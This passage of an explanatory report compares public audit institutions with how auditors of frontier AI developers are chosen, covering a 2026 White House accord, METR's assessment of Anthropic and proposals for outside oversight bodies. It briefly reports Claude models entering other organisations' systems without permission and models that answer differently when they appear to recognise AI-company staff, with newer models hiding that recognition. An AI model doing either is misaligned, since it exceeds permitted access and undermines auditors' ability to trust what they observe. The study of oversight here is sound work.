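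In related work, Schelker also associates more expert auditors with higher ratings. In one version of the Italian study, Vannutelli reports larger effects where auditors had more expertise, but in small municipalities most of the improvement came from accountants who were new to municipal work. These newcomers had about as much general accounting experience as the veterans, so they may have lacked local connections more than skill.

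### Why country comparisons mislead

Only one study in this group looks directly at national audit offices. Blume and Voigt (2011), in *Does organizational design of supreme audit institutions matter?*, compared up to 40 countries. They tested whether an audit office's independence, mandate, organisation or record of getting recommendations carried out was associated with better fiscal policy, more effective and less corrupt government, or higher productivity. They found no clear effect of any of them, except that people perceived more corruption in countries whose audit office was a court.

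The evidence is too weak to show that audit offices are superfluous, a possibility raised by the subtitle of a 2007 working version, "Supremely Superfluous?". With only forty countries, and even without other complications, the true correlation between independence and corruption would have to be about 0.43 for such a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Independence would then account for 18 per cent of the variation in corruption between countries, which is a lot to expect from the legal status of one office.

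Corruption can also influence how independent an auditor is. A country may give its auditor strong protection because corruption is severe, or because foreign lenders demand it, and independence will then appear alongside corruption. An effective auditor also exposes hidden wrongdoing, which can raise *perceived* corruption while reducing actual corruption. The result for audit courts has a similar problem, because countries with such courts often share a French-influenced legal tradition that may affect corruption in other ways.

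The measure of independence was weak too. *Supreme Audit Institutions* (Blume and Voigt, 2007) relied on an early-1990s survey of audit offices and a 2003 survey of budget procedures. An office's answers about its formal position may reveal little about how much pressure it faces.

### Independence in law and in practice

An auditor is independent in law if statutes or a constitution forbid others to control the office, and independent in practice if nobody does control it. An auditor can be independent in law but not in practice, because a legal protection works only if somebody enforces it, and the people best placed to enforce it may be the ones who gain from breaking it.

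Scoring an audit office's independence from statutes alone can overstate or understate it. A researcher who scored GAO from the U.S. Code would give it the same marks in 2024 and 2026, even though agencies refused it records during that time and the commission that should have recommended its next head did not meet. Scoring Britain this way would understate independence, because the practice of having an opposition MP chair the Public Accounts Committee is not in the 2011 Act.

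*Global Project on SAI Independence* (2025), by the OECD and INTOSAI's development arm, IDI, says that many countries have laws in line with the Mexico Declaration, but that these laws often fail to protect auditors from political pressure.

The most recent worldwide figures come from an INTOSAI survey of 166 audit offices, published in its 2023 stocktaking report. The OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions*, part of a May 2026 report, gives the main results. Only 44 per cent of offices said they had timely, unrestricted access to the information they needed, down from 70 per cent in 2017. At least 40 per cent reported major interference in how they carried out their budgets. The OECD says this was the third survey in a row to show a decline in independence.

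The offices were reporting on themselves, so some of the fall in access may reflect franker answers or a different mix of respondents. An office under very heavy pressure may also not feel free to say so. But changes in the law alone can't easily explain a fall of 26 points in about six years, since few countries rewrite their audit statutes that often.

The World Bank's 2021 index also found weaknesses in the formal rules. In most of the 118 countries it covered, the government's budget office had to approve the auditor's budget, and only 22 countries fully met the standard for control over staffing.

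### Which parts of the GAO and NAO design have been tested

| Part | Closest evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Reports in Gujarat and budgets in Italy improved when the audited body lost the choice | Nomination by a president or prime minister with legislators' consent |
| Term | Italy and the American states give some support to a ban on reappointment | Whether ten or fifteen years works better than a shorter single term |
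| Removal | Italian auditors were hard to dismiss even under the old system | Whether protection from dismissal makes reports more candid |
| Resources | Gujarat's central fund and adequate fee, as part of a package | Whether a legislature is a better paymaster than the executive |
| Access | No study here isolates it | Rights to records, subpoenas and lawsuits |
| What follows a report | Conduct in Gujarat and Brazil responded to likely penalties | Public hearings and years of follow-up on recommendations |

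The evidence on appointment is the strongest, but it does not favour the American procedure. In Gujarat and Italy, a lottery chose the auditor. In the United States, the president nominates GAO's head, which is closer to Italy's old system than to the lottery that replaced it. The British procedure is somewhere in between. A lottery works when thousands of accountants can do the job about equally well, but it would be a reckless way to pick a country's only national auditor.

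None of the six protections provides for rechecks like Gujarat's, so an audit office can have all six and still do careless work that no outsider checks.

Researchers are unlikely to be able to isolate the effects of the remaining parts, because each country has one national audit office and seldom changes its rules. When Britain limited its auditor to ten years in 2011, the same Act gave the NAO a new board, and the government was cutting spending across its departments. Nobody could tell from the NAO's later reports which of these changes had caused which effects.

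The work is also harder to check. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same chimney ten days later and see whether the auditor had lied. No instrument can measure whether a defence programme was good value, so an auditor takes much less risk by judging it leniently. Independence may well matter more for that kind of audit than for smoke readings, but its effect will be harder to prove.

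## How auditors of AI developers are chosen today

The largest American AI developers choose their own outside auditors. Six companies have promised the White House that each will hire one by 31 December 2026, but they can decide whom to hire, on what terms and for how long. One of the six, Anthropic, had already let an outside group work inside the company for eleven weeks. The group published its findings in November, after Anthropic had removed parts of them.

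### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is two pages long and voluntary, and "super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones:

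1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
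4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Real incidents supported the worry about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents during testing.

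The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for the controls by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. By the same date they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

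Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract with an auditor on New Year's Eve. Its board committee could review compliance a month later, probably before the auditor had found anything.

Few of the six protections that GAO and the NAO rely on have any counterpart in the accord.

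| Part | Under the accord |
|---|---|
| Appointment | The company hires the auditor |
| Term | No minimum length, and no limit on rehiring |
| Removal | No restriction |
| Resources | No rule on the fee or on who pays it |
| Access | No stated right to records, staff or models |
| What follows a report | A committee of the company's own board receives it and should see that the company fixes the problems |

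The company will presumably pay the auditor it hires, and can end the contract or let it lapse. Neither the public nor the government has a right to see the report.

The board committee is the closest thing in the accord to an outside body. Independent directors don't run the company day to day, and some will want to hear bad news before it becomes a scandal. But they are still part of the company, and whoever controls it can usually replace them. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes. The committee also has a weaker role than the audit committee of a company listed on an American stock exchange. By law, that audit committee must itself hire, pay and oversee the firm that audits the accounts. The accord gives its committee the auditor's reports but does not expressly let it choose the auditor.

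Auditors have complained about the gaps. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who may do an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. In one of her examples, a firm helps design a company's safety controls and then gives them a good report. In another, the company and the evaluator agree on a narrow scope, and customers take the favourable result as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants minimum qualifications, independent checks on the quality of the work and disclosure of commercial ties. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adds that without rules, careful auditors will lose business to careless ones who charge less.

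Both writers work in the business and would gain from rules that favour established firms. Their argument is still good, and it matches what happened in Gujarat, where factories typically paid their auditors much less than a proper audit cost.

The gaps may get filled, since the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. For now, the companies to be audited are writing the standards. The president told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

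### The auditors named so far

The White House's list of deadlines doesn't name any auditors. Anthropic named some in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The main one is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. The others are SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was also in early talks with several more organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

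Anthropic also said that an evaluator needs expertise in testing frontier models, including an understanding of how the tests can mislead, as well as independence. For Anthropic, independence means, among other things, holding no equity in the company under evaluation. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best example so far of what an invited assessor can do. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, trying to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters because if AI systems do more and more of the building of their successors, capabilities could improve faster than anyone can prepare for. An outsider can properly check whether this is happening only from inside the company.

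Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's visit to Anthropic. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and the assessment took roughly half a year of one person's work in total. The team interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

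In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), METR's team has six members, who get company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its main estimate was 1.9, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its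 models less closely to the tests than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

#### Who decided what the public could read

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

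METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. A document explaining what speeds up one company's research would be very useful to its competitors, and helping them would make things worse if AI is advancing too quickly. But Anthropic decided what to remove while it was also the company under assessment. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. Outside experts would have been most useful in interpreting this evidence,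 but they can't see it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that redactions also affected another central conclusion, that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September that the company would not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. As far as an outsider can tell, Anthropic kept this promise. METR published a second document on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which compared the company's public statements in August with a private version of the same report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

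In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two, and that it called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but it resembles the lenient judgement calls that a financial auditor can make for a client. Readers learned of the difference only because an outsider had seen both versions.

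#### How independent was METR?

The Associated Press called METR "an independent monitoring group" in a story carried as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's record supports the description. It took no fee, and it had already criticised Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly designed questions. Anthropic could then have chosen a friendlier assessor, but it gave METR more access. This counts against the simplest worry about company-chosen assessors, that a company will drop them after their first critical report.

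However, METR has no right to return, and it depends on several developers for access. It lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic as companies it has worked with on trial risk assessments, and they have also given it access and free use of their models. Because METR exists to study frontier AI, it has a lot to lose if developers withdraw that access, even if none of them pays it.

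Other critics worry more about friendship than pressure. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo says auditors with a badge and a desk at the company go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also insists that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. They probably can't get enough of that access without spending a lot of time in the building. GAO's auditors also work closely with the agencies they audit, but their careers don't depend on the agencies inviting them back.

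METR may also be a poor guide to the auditors that companies hire by 31 December. A commercial firm that works for a fee and hopes to keep the contract would be much closer to the Gujarat auditors' position than METR was.

### What the law requires

California and New York have the best-known American laws on frontier AI safety, and neither makes a developer hire an outside auditor.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to having third parties assess those risks and the measures against them. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by reporting that. In 2024, Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047,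 that would have required yearly independent audits from 2026. A draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators dropped that clause before the final vote.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the 2026 amendments brought it largely into line with California's law. They also provide for an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, but the office is not responsible for choosing developers' auditors.

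The European Union comes closest to requiring outside assessment, through its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test any model that poses "systemic risk", in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they could not appoint suitable evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days.

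Under the code, the developer still picks the evaluator but must explain its choice to the EU's AI Office. Developers can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025. The AI Act itself requires tests of the riskiest models but lets the developer carry them out. The European Commission can, however, appoint its own experts to examine a model.

The code's external evaluators test models, but a model can pass every test while its developer handles security carelessly or plays down its own findings. METR had to examine Anthropic itself, as well as its models, to see that the company's public wording was weaker than its private estimate.

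### A proposed definition and four levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper that Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous check of a developer by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and now leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers.

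This definition is demanding enough to exclude an outsider's tests of a public chatbot, however good they are. METR's review of the August report meets the first half of the definition, because METR compared a claim with the private evidence for it. The second half is harder for anyone to meet because, as Krywko notes, there is no standard yet for a rigorous audit.

Audits also differ greatly in how much they prove, so Brundage and his colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". An audit at the first level examines particular systems over a limited period. Verification at the fourth level is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and his colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's work at Anthropic was unusually thorough by current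 standards but fell far short of the fourth level, because it lasted only eleven weeks and relied largely on data that Anthropic supplied.

The levels would help with Desai's complaint that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. If each report had to state its level, a customer could at least tell a brief check from a deep one.

The paper treats an auditor's financial dependence on the developer as a conflict of interest that needs safeguards, including disclosing financial ties and looking for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the client. It does not rule out payment by the developer, which is the normal arrangement in financial auditing. Disclosure is the easiest of these safeguards to adopt and probably the weakest, because it gives readers a reason to distrust a report without telling them what an honest one would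 have contained. Factories in Gujarat openly paid their auditors, who still reported false readings.

### Why developers want to choose

Developers' best reason for wanting to pick their assessors is that few people know how to examine a frontier model. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a role that nobody on the audit side understands will go unaudited. Examining a model is also hard because its behaviour can depend on who seems to be using it. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. An inexperienced auditor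 could therefore wrongly assume that a model behaves as well with other users as it does in an audit.

A developer knows better than most institutions who can do this work. It also knows which assessors are likely to miss things, and outsiders could not easily tell if it chose one of them. The shortage of experts is a good reason to listen to developers about who is competent, but not to let them make the final choice.

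Security is the second reason. Anthropic explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. METR has worked with several of Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic has to trust METR's staff not to pass secrets between companies. A developer forced to admit an auditor it had not vetted might write less down. But governments already deal with this problem. GAO sends cleared staff into secret weapons programmes without letting the Pentagon pick the Comptroller General. A developer could be allowed to object to a particular person on security grounds without being allowed to choose the firm.

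Companies can also point out that cooperation has worked. METR had no legal right to anything, but it got interviews, internal data and a confidential report. GAO has statutory authority, yet in 2026 it could not get full answers about DOGE from any of six agencies. An unwelcome auditor may learn very little, even with the law on its side. But when audits depend on invitations, the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to issue them. Anthropic had been calling for outside scrutiny, so its experience is weak evidence of how a reluctant developer would behave.

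The last argument is speed. METR published its findings a week after its time at Anthropic ended, while GAO's audit of DOGE took 18 months. Frontier developers release new models every few months, and a report on a model the company has already replaced is of limited use. If a public body had to search for an auditor before each assessment, the results would often come too late. That delay comes from appointing an auditor separately for every job. GAO doesn't look for a new Comptroller General each time it opens an audit, and an auditor who held the post for years would already know the company when the next model was ready.

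## Tying an AGI developer's auditor to an outside body

If a developer shouldn't have the final say over who audits it, somebody else must choose the auditor, pay the fee and protect the job. The argument for giving these powers to an outside body has three premises:

1. An auditor who depends on the developer will soften findings.
2. Moving appointment, pay and removal to an outside body ends that dependence.
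3. The outside body is willing and able to defend the auditor.

If all three are true, an auditor can report a serious flaw without risking their job or next contract. There is good experimental evidence that dependent auditors soften their findings. Whether an outside body will defend its auditor is much less certain and varies from body to body.

### Dependence on the developer

In the Gujarat trial, the same audit firms reported more honestly when factories stopped choosing and paying them. Stan reports that six AI companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, but these companies will choose and pay their auditors, as the factories used to. METR criticised Anthropic and later got more access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that assessors who need a developer's cooperation to see its next model may feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings.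 Making the fee independent of the result doesn't solve this, since the assessor can still worry about future work.

Auditors' dependence on developers can make clean reports much less reliable, even if many auditors resist it. Suppose that ten out of forty audits concern a developer with a serious hidden flaw. Candid auditors report nine of the ten flaws, so one of their 31 clean reports is wrong. Auditors who depend on the developers report only five of the flaws, so five of their 35 clean reports are wrong. The chance that a clean report is wrong rises from 3 per cent to 14 per cent, and readers can't tell which reports to distrust.

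Having an outside body appoint and pay the auditor removes the most obvious forms of dependence. But the auditor still needs company staff to open the files and explain them, and may own shares in the developer or hope to work there later. Brundage and his colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies, and that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. They recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. The second premise is therefore true only if the outside body also guarantees access and restricts the auditor's shareholdings and later jobs.

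An auditor tied to an outside body depends on that body instead of on the developer. A legislature that wants a scandal may welcome harsh findings whether or not they are fair, and a ministry that promotes its national AI industry may prefer mild ones. This arrangement helps only if the outside body wants an accurate report more than the developer does.

### Will the outside body defend its auditor?

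Congress has an uneven record of defending GAO. In 2026 the commission that should have recommended GAO's next head never met, and House appropriators tried to cut the office's budget. But the Senate kept GAO's funding, and one retiring senator has so far kept a disputed nominee out of a batch vote. GAO has relied more on individual members with the power to block something than on Congress as a whole. An outside body can probably defend an auditor more reliably if a few of its members can stop an attack without a majority.

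A willing defender also needs some power over the audited body. Government departments need money from Congress every year, yet some have refused GAO's requests. A private developer needs customers, chips and electricity, none of which Congress supplies. Unless a law penalizes obstructing the audit, the outside body can do little more than complain.

Four kinds of outside body could oversee the auditor. Published proposals describe two of them, a regulator that oversees AI auditors and a regulator of this kind controlled jointly by several governments. Giving the job to Congress or to a company's trust is an extrapolation from how those institutions work now.

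| Part | Congress | Regulator, on the accounting model | Company trust | Several governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President and Senate for GAO; congressional leaders could choose the head of a new office that only reports | The regulator chooses the overseers, but companies choose their auditors | Trustees could choose the auditor | Governments would choose jointly |
| Term | Fifteen years, once, at GAO | Five years, at most twice, for overseers | Whatever the trustees offer | Whatever the governments agree |
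| Removal | Impeachment or joint resolution at GAO | The regulator can dismiss overseers at will | Trustees, whose powers stockholders can change | Several governments would have to consent |
| Resources | Annual vote | Compulsory fee, which the regulator must approve | The company's money | Contributions that a government could withhold |
| Access | Little at private firms without a new law | Overseers can inspect the audit firms' work | Directors can order staff to cooperate | The host country would have to allow it |
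| What follows a report | Hearings and perhaps legislation | Overseers can punish bad auditors | Trustees can replace directors | Publicity and diplomatic pressure |

### A legislature

GAO could not audit a private developer today because it has no general right to see a private company's records. Two members of the House have drafted a bill that would give GAO some AI work, including a study of how well developers protect their model weights (the files that make up a trained model). Such a study would be far more limited than a regular audit.

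Congress could instead create a new office. *Slaughter* leaves room for agencies that assist Congress, though Roberts added that Congress may not "foist those agencies upon the President" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). He also accepted that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power" (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). His examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, so an office that inspects private companies for Congress would be legally untested.

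If the office only investigated and reported, congressional leaders could probably appoint its head without the president. That would be an advantage over GAO, whose power to sue makes such an appointment risky. But the office would need somebody else to punish a developer that refused to cooperate.

### A regulator that inspects auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Each listed company still hires an accounting firm to audit it, and the board registers these firms, sets their auditing standards, inspects their work and punishes bad audits.

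Under the U.S. Code, the board is a nonprofit corporation outside the government. It has five full-time members, only two of whom may be accountants. They serve five-year terms and can be reappointed once. The board can pay its staff at private-sector rates, which would matter a great deal in AI. It is funded mainly by a compulsory fee divided among listed companies by market value, so Congress doesn't vote on the budget. In 2026 the companies' share is $280.3 million, and a company with 1 per cent of their combined market value pays about $2.8 million.

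The board's weak point is its dependence on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The SEC appoints the members and must approve the budget and the fee. The D.C. Circuit (2008), a federal appeals court, explained that the SEC can also set the board's rules, overturn its sanctions and take away its powers. The statute let the SEC dismiss members only for reasons such as wilfully abusing their authority. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010 because it assumed that the SEC's own commissioners were also protected from dismissal by the president, and thought that two layers of protection left the president too little control.

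Richard Chambers, a former head of the Institute of Internal Auditors, says dismissing board members has since become almost "a rite of passage for each new SEC chair". CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026) reports that the chairs appointed in Trump's first term and under Biden each replaced all the members they had inherited. Paul Atkins, the current chair, announced four new members in January 2026. Two of the members they replaced had terms running to October 2026 and October 2027.

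One of the new members, Mark Calabria, also held a senior post at OMB. Another chaired the credit union regulator and said he would stay there until he had a successor. Both roles seem to conflict with the statute's rule that members work full time and have no other job.

The fee hasn't protected the board's budget either. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* reports that the budget fell by 9.4 per cent in 2026 and the chair's pay by 52 per cent, to about $323,000. The board planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. Atkins had called the members' salaries disproportionately high, and he may have been right, since the chair had been earning more than $600,000. But the SEC could make the same cuts to punish a board for being too strict.

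Some critics think the board is too independent. An attempt in Congress to abolish it as a separate body failed in 2025. Christina Ho, a former member, wants the SEC to absorb it within three years, so that audit oversight is subject to congressional budgeting and the other rules for government agencies (Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB Board Member Calls for Sweeping Reforms to Audit Regulator*). She has a point, because a body that charges compulsory fees and punishes firms should answer to somebody. But under her plan the people overseeing auditors would depend even more on the president. Gibson Dunn reads *Slaughter* as covering any multi-member agency that exercises executive power (*Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*). The SEC fits that description, so the president can probably now dismiss its commissioners at will.

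#### Proposals to copy the model for AI

Brundage and his colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The government would have final approval of its standards. The nonprofit might check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. People from outside the AI and auditing companies would have significant representation on its board.

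The House bill mentioned above takes a similar approach. It is a June 2026 discussion draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain an auditor licensed by a centre in the Commerce Department. The centre could revoke a licence for serious failures of independence. Audits would take place at least twice a year, and the centre's director could request more (ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*).

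A licensing requirement would deter the worst auditors, but developers could still choose the most lenient firm on the approved list. The commerce secretary, who works for the president, would appoint the centre's director.

The centre already exists, but its recent history is a reason for caution. A new director appointed in April 2026 was fired within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more than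 its present $10 million a year, but an auditor with those ties would have to worry about how the White House felt about each developer.

The draft partly addresses this problem by letting state attorneys general choose to receive the audit reports and enforce the rules themselves. The aim, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), is that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". The president cannot dismiss a state attorney general. This is the draft's best idea for protecting auditors, though it protects their findings more than the auditors themselves.

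Google has proposed a different regulator, modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under SEC supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls this a reasonable choice of institution but says much remains undefined. Like the EU's code, the plan centres on testing models rather than auditing the companies that build them.

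### A company trust

Some developers could protect an auditor without waiting for a law. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees meant to make directors balance the public benefit against investors' interests. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board, and will eventually have the power to elect a majority. The trust's stated job is to choose directors and advise the company, but its trustees could in principle also appoint the auditor and receive the full report.

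This would give the auditor good access. A director could order the staff to hand over a file the same day, while a government auditor might spend months in court to get it. The trustees could also replace directors who ignored a report, which is a stronger power than GAO has over any department.

However, the trust isn't fully outside the company. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow over time. The same account describes this power as a "failsafe" against the trustees, and investors do need some remedy if trustees behave badly. But stockholders could use it most easily when the trust was costing them a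 lot of money, for example by backing an auditor whose report delayed a release.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the company and long-standing groups of stockholders, rather than the trustees, can enforce the trust agreement. A trustee trying to protect an auditor might therefore need help from people who want the auditor removed. A trust also covers only the company that sets it up, and a developer with something to hide is unlikely to set up a strong one.

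### Several governments

A national government may want its own developers to win a race to build AGI, and may prefer not to hear that one of them is unsafe. Brundage and his colleagues propose letting several governments appoint and remove members of the body that oversees auditors, to make it harder for one government to capture that body. Having several governments jointly appoint the developers' auditor would go further than this proposal.

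The United Nations Board of Auditors is a precedent. The General Assembly appoints the audit chiefs of three member states to the board for six-year terms, and they cannot serve two in a row. No single government can dismiss them. But they audit the UN, which its members fund and control, whereas an auditor of AGI developers would have to enter private companies in foreign countries.

The host government could refuse to admit the outside body's auditors. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty days later. An American president who wanted to shut out foreign auditors could cite national security and would probably have wide support in Congress.

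Governments have begun to cooperate on testing models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Commission, formed a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. All of them except the United States took part in a joint test of AI agents announced in July 2025. China, the other main home of frontier developers, wasn't in the network.

In a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed levels of assurance that go up to "treaty-grade verification", which rival governments would need before they could rely on each other's audits. The tools for this don't exist yet. For now, allied governments could more realistically check some of a national auditor's work than replace the auditor.

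### A worked design

None of the four bodies is strong on all six parts of the protection, but a law could combine their better features. Consider a hypothetical American office that audits private developers with revenue above $500 million, the threshold in the Trahan–Obernolte draft. Congress has not adopted anything like it. Its rules would be:

- The head serves a single seven-year term and can never return. For two years after leaving, the head may not work for a developer or hold shares in one.
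- A panel of eight members of Congress, four from each party, appoints the head by at least five votes. Dismissal takes six votes, a public hearing and one of a short list of causes.
- The panel keeps a reserve list of three candidates, each approved by at least five votes, and renews it every two years. If it has not filled a vacancy within 120 days, the Clerk of the House draws a name from the list by lot. Until then, a deputy whom the last head chose runs the office with the same protection from dismissal.
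- A levy on developers pays for the office, under a formula in the law.
- Auditors may enter a developer's premises, read its records, interview its staff and test its models, including unreleased ones.
- The office publishes its findings. The developer must reply within 60 days, and the panel must hold a hearing within 90.

A seven-year term spans at least three House elections, so one angry Congress could not wait for the head's term to end. Fifteen years would be too long for auditing AI, because an auditor who took office in 2011, before the neural networks behind today's models had shown much promise, would still have been in charge in 2026.

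The office would investigate and report but give no orders, so Congress should be able to keep control of appointment under *Buckley* and removal under *Bowsher v. Synar*. State attorneys general would enforce the access rules in court.

The levy could copy the accounting board's formula, with revenue in place of market value. A developer with revenue *r* would pay *B* × *r*/*R*, where *B* is the office's budget and *R* is all developers' combined revenue. A good report would not reduce its bill. With a budget of $100 million, the annual sum that the House draft would authorise for the Commerce Department's centre, a developer with 40 per cent of the revenue would pay $40 million. If the developers' combined revenue were $100 billion, the levy would take 0.1 per cent of it.

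#### A partisan nomination

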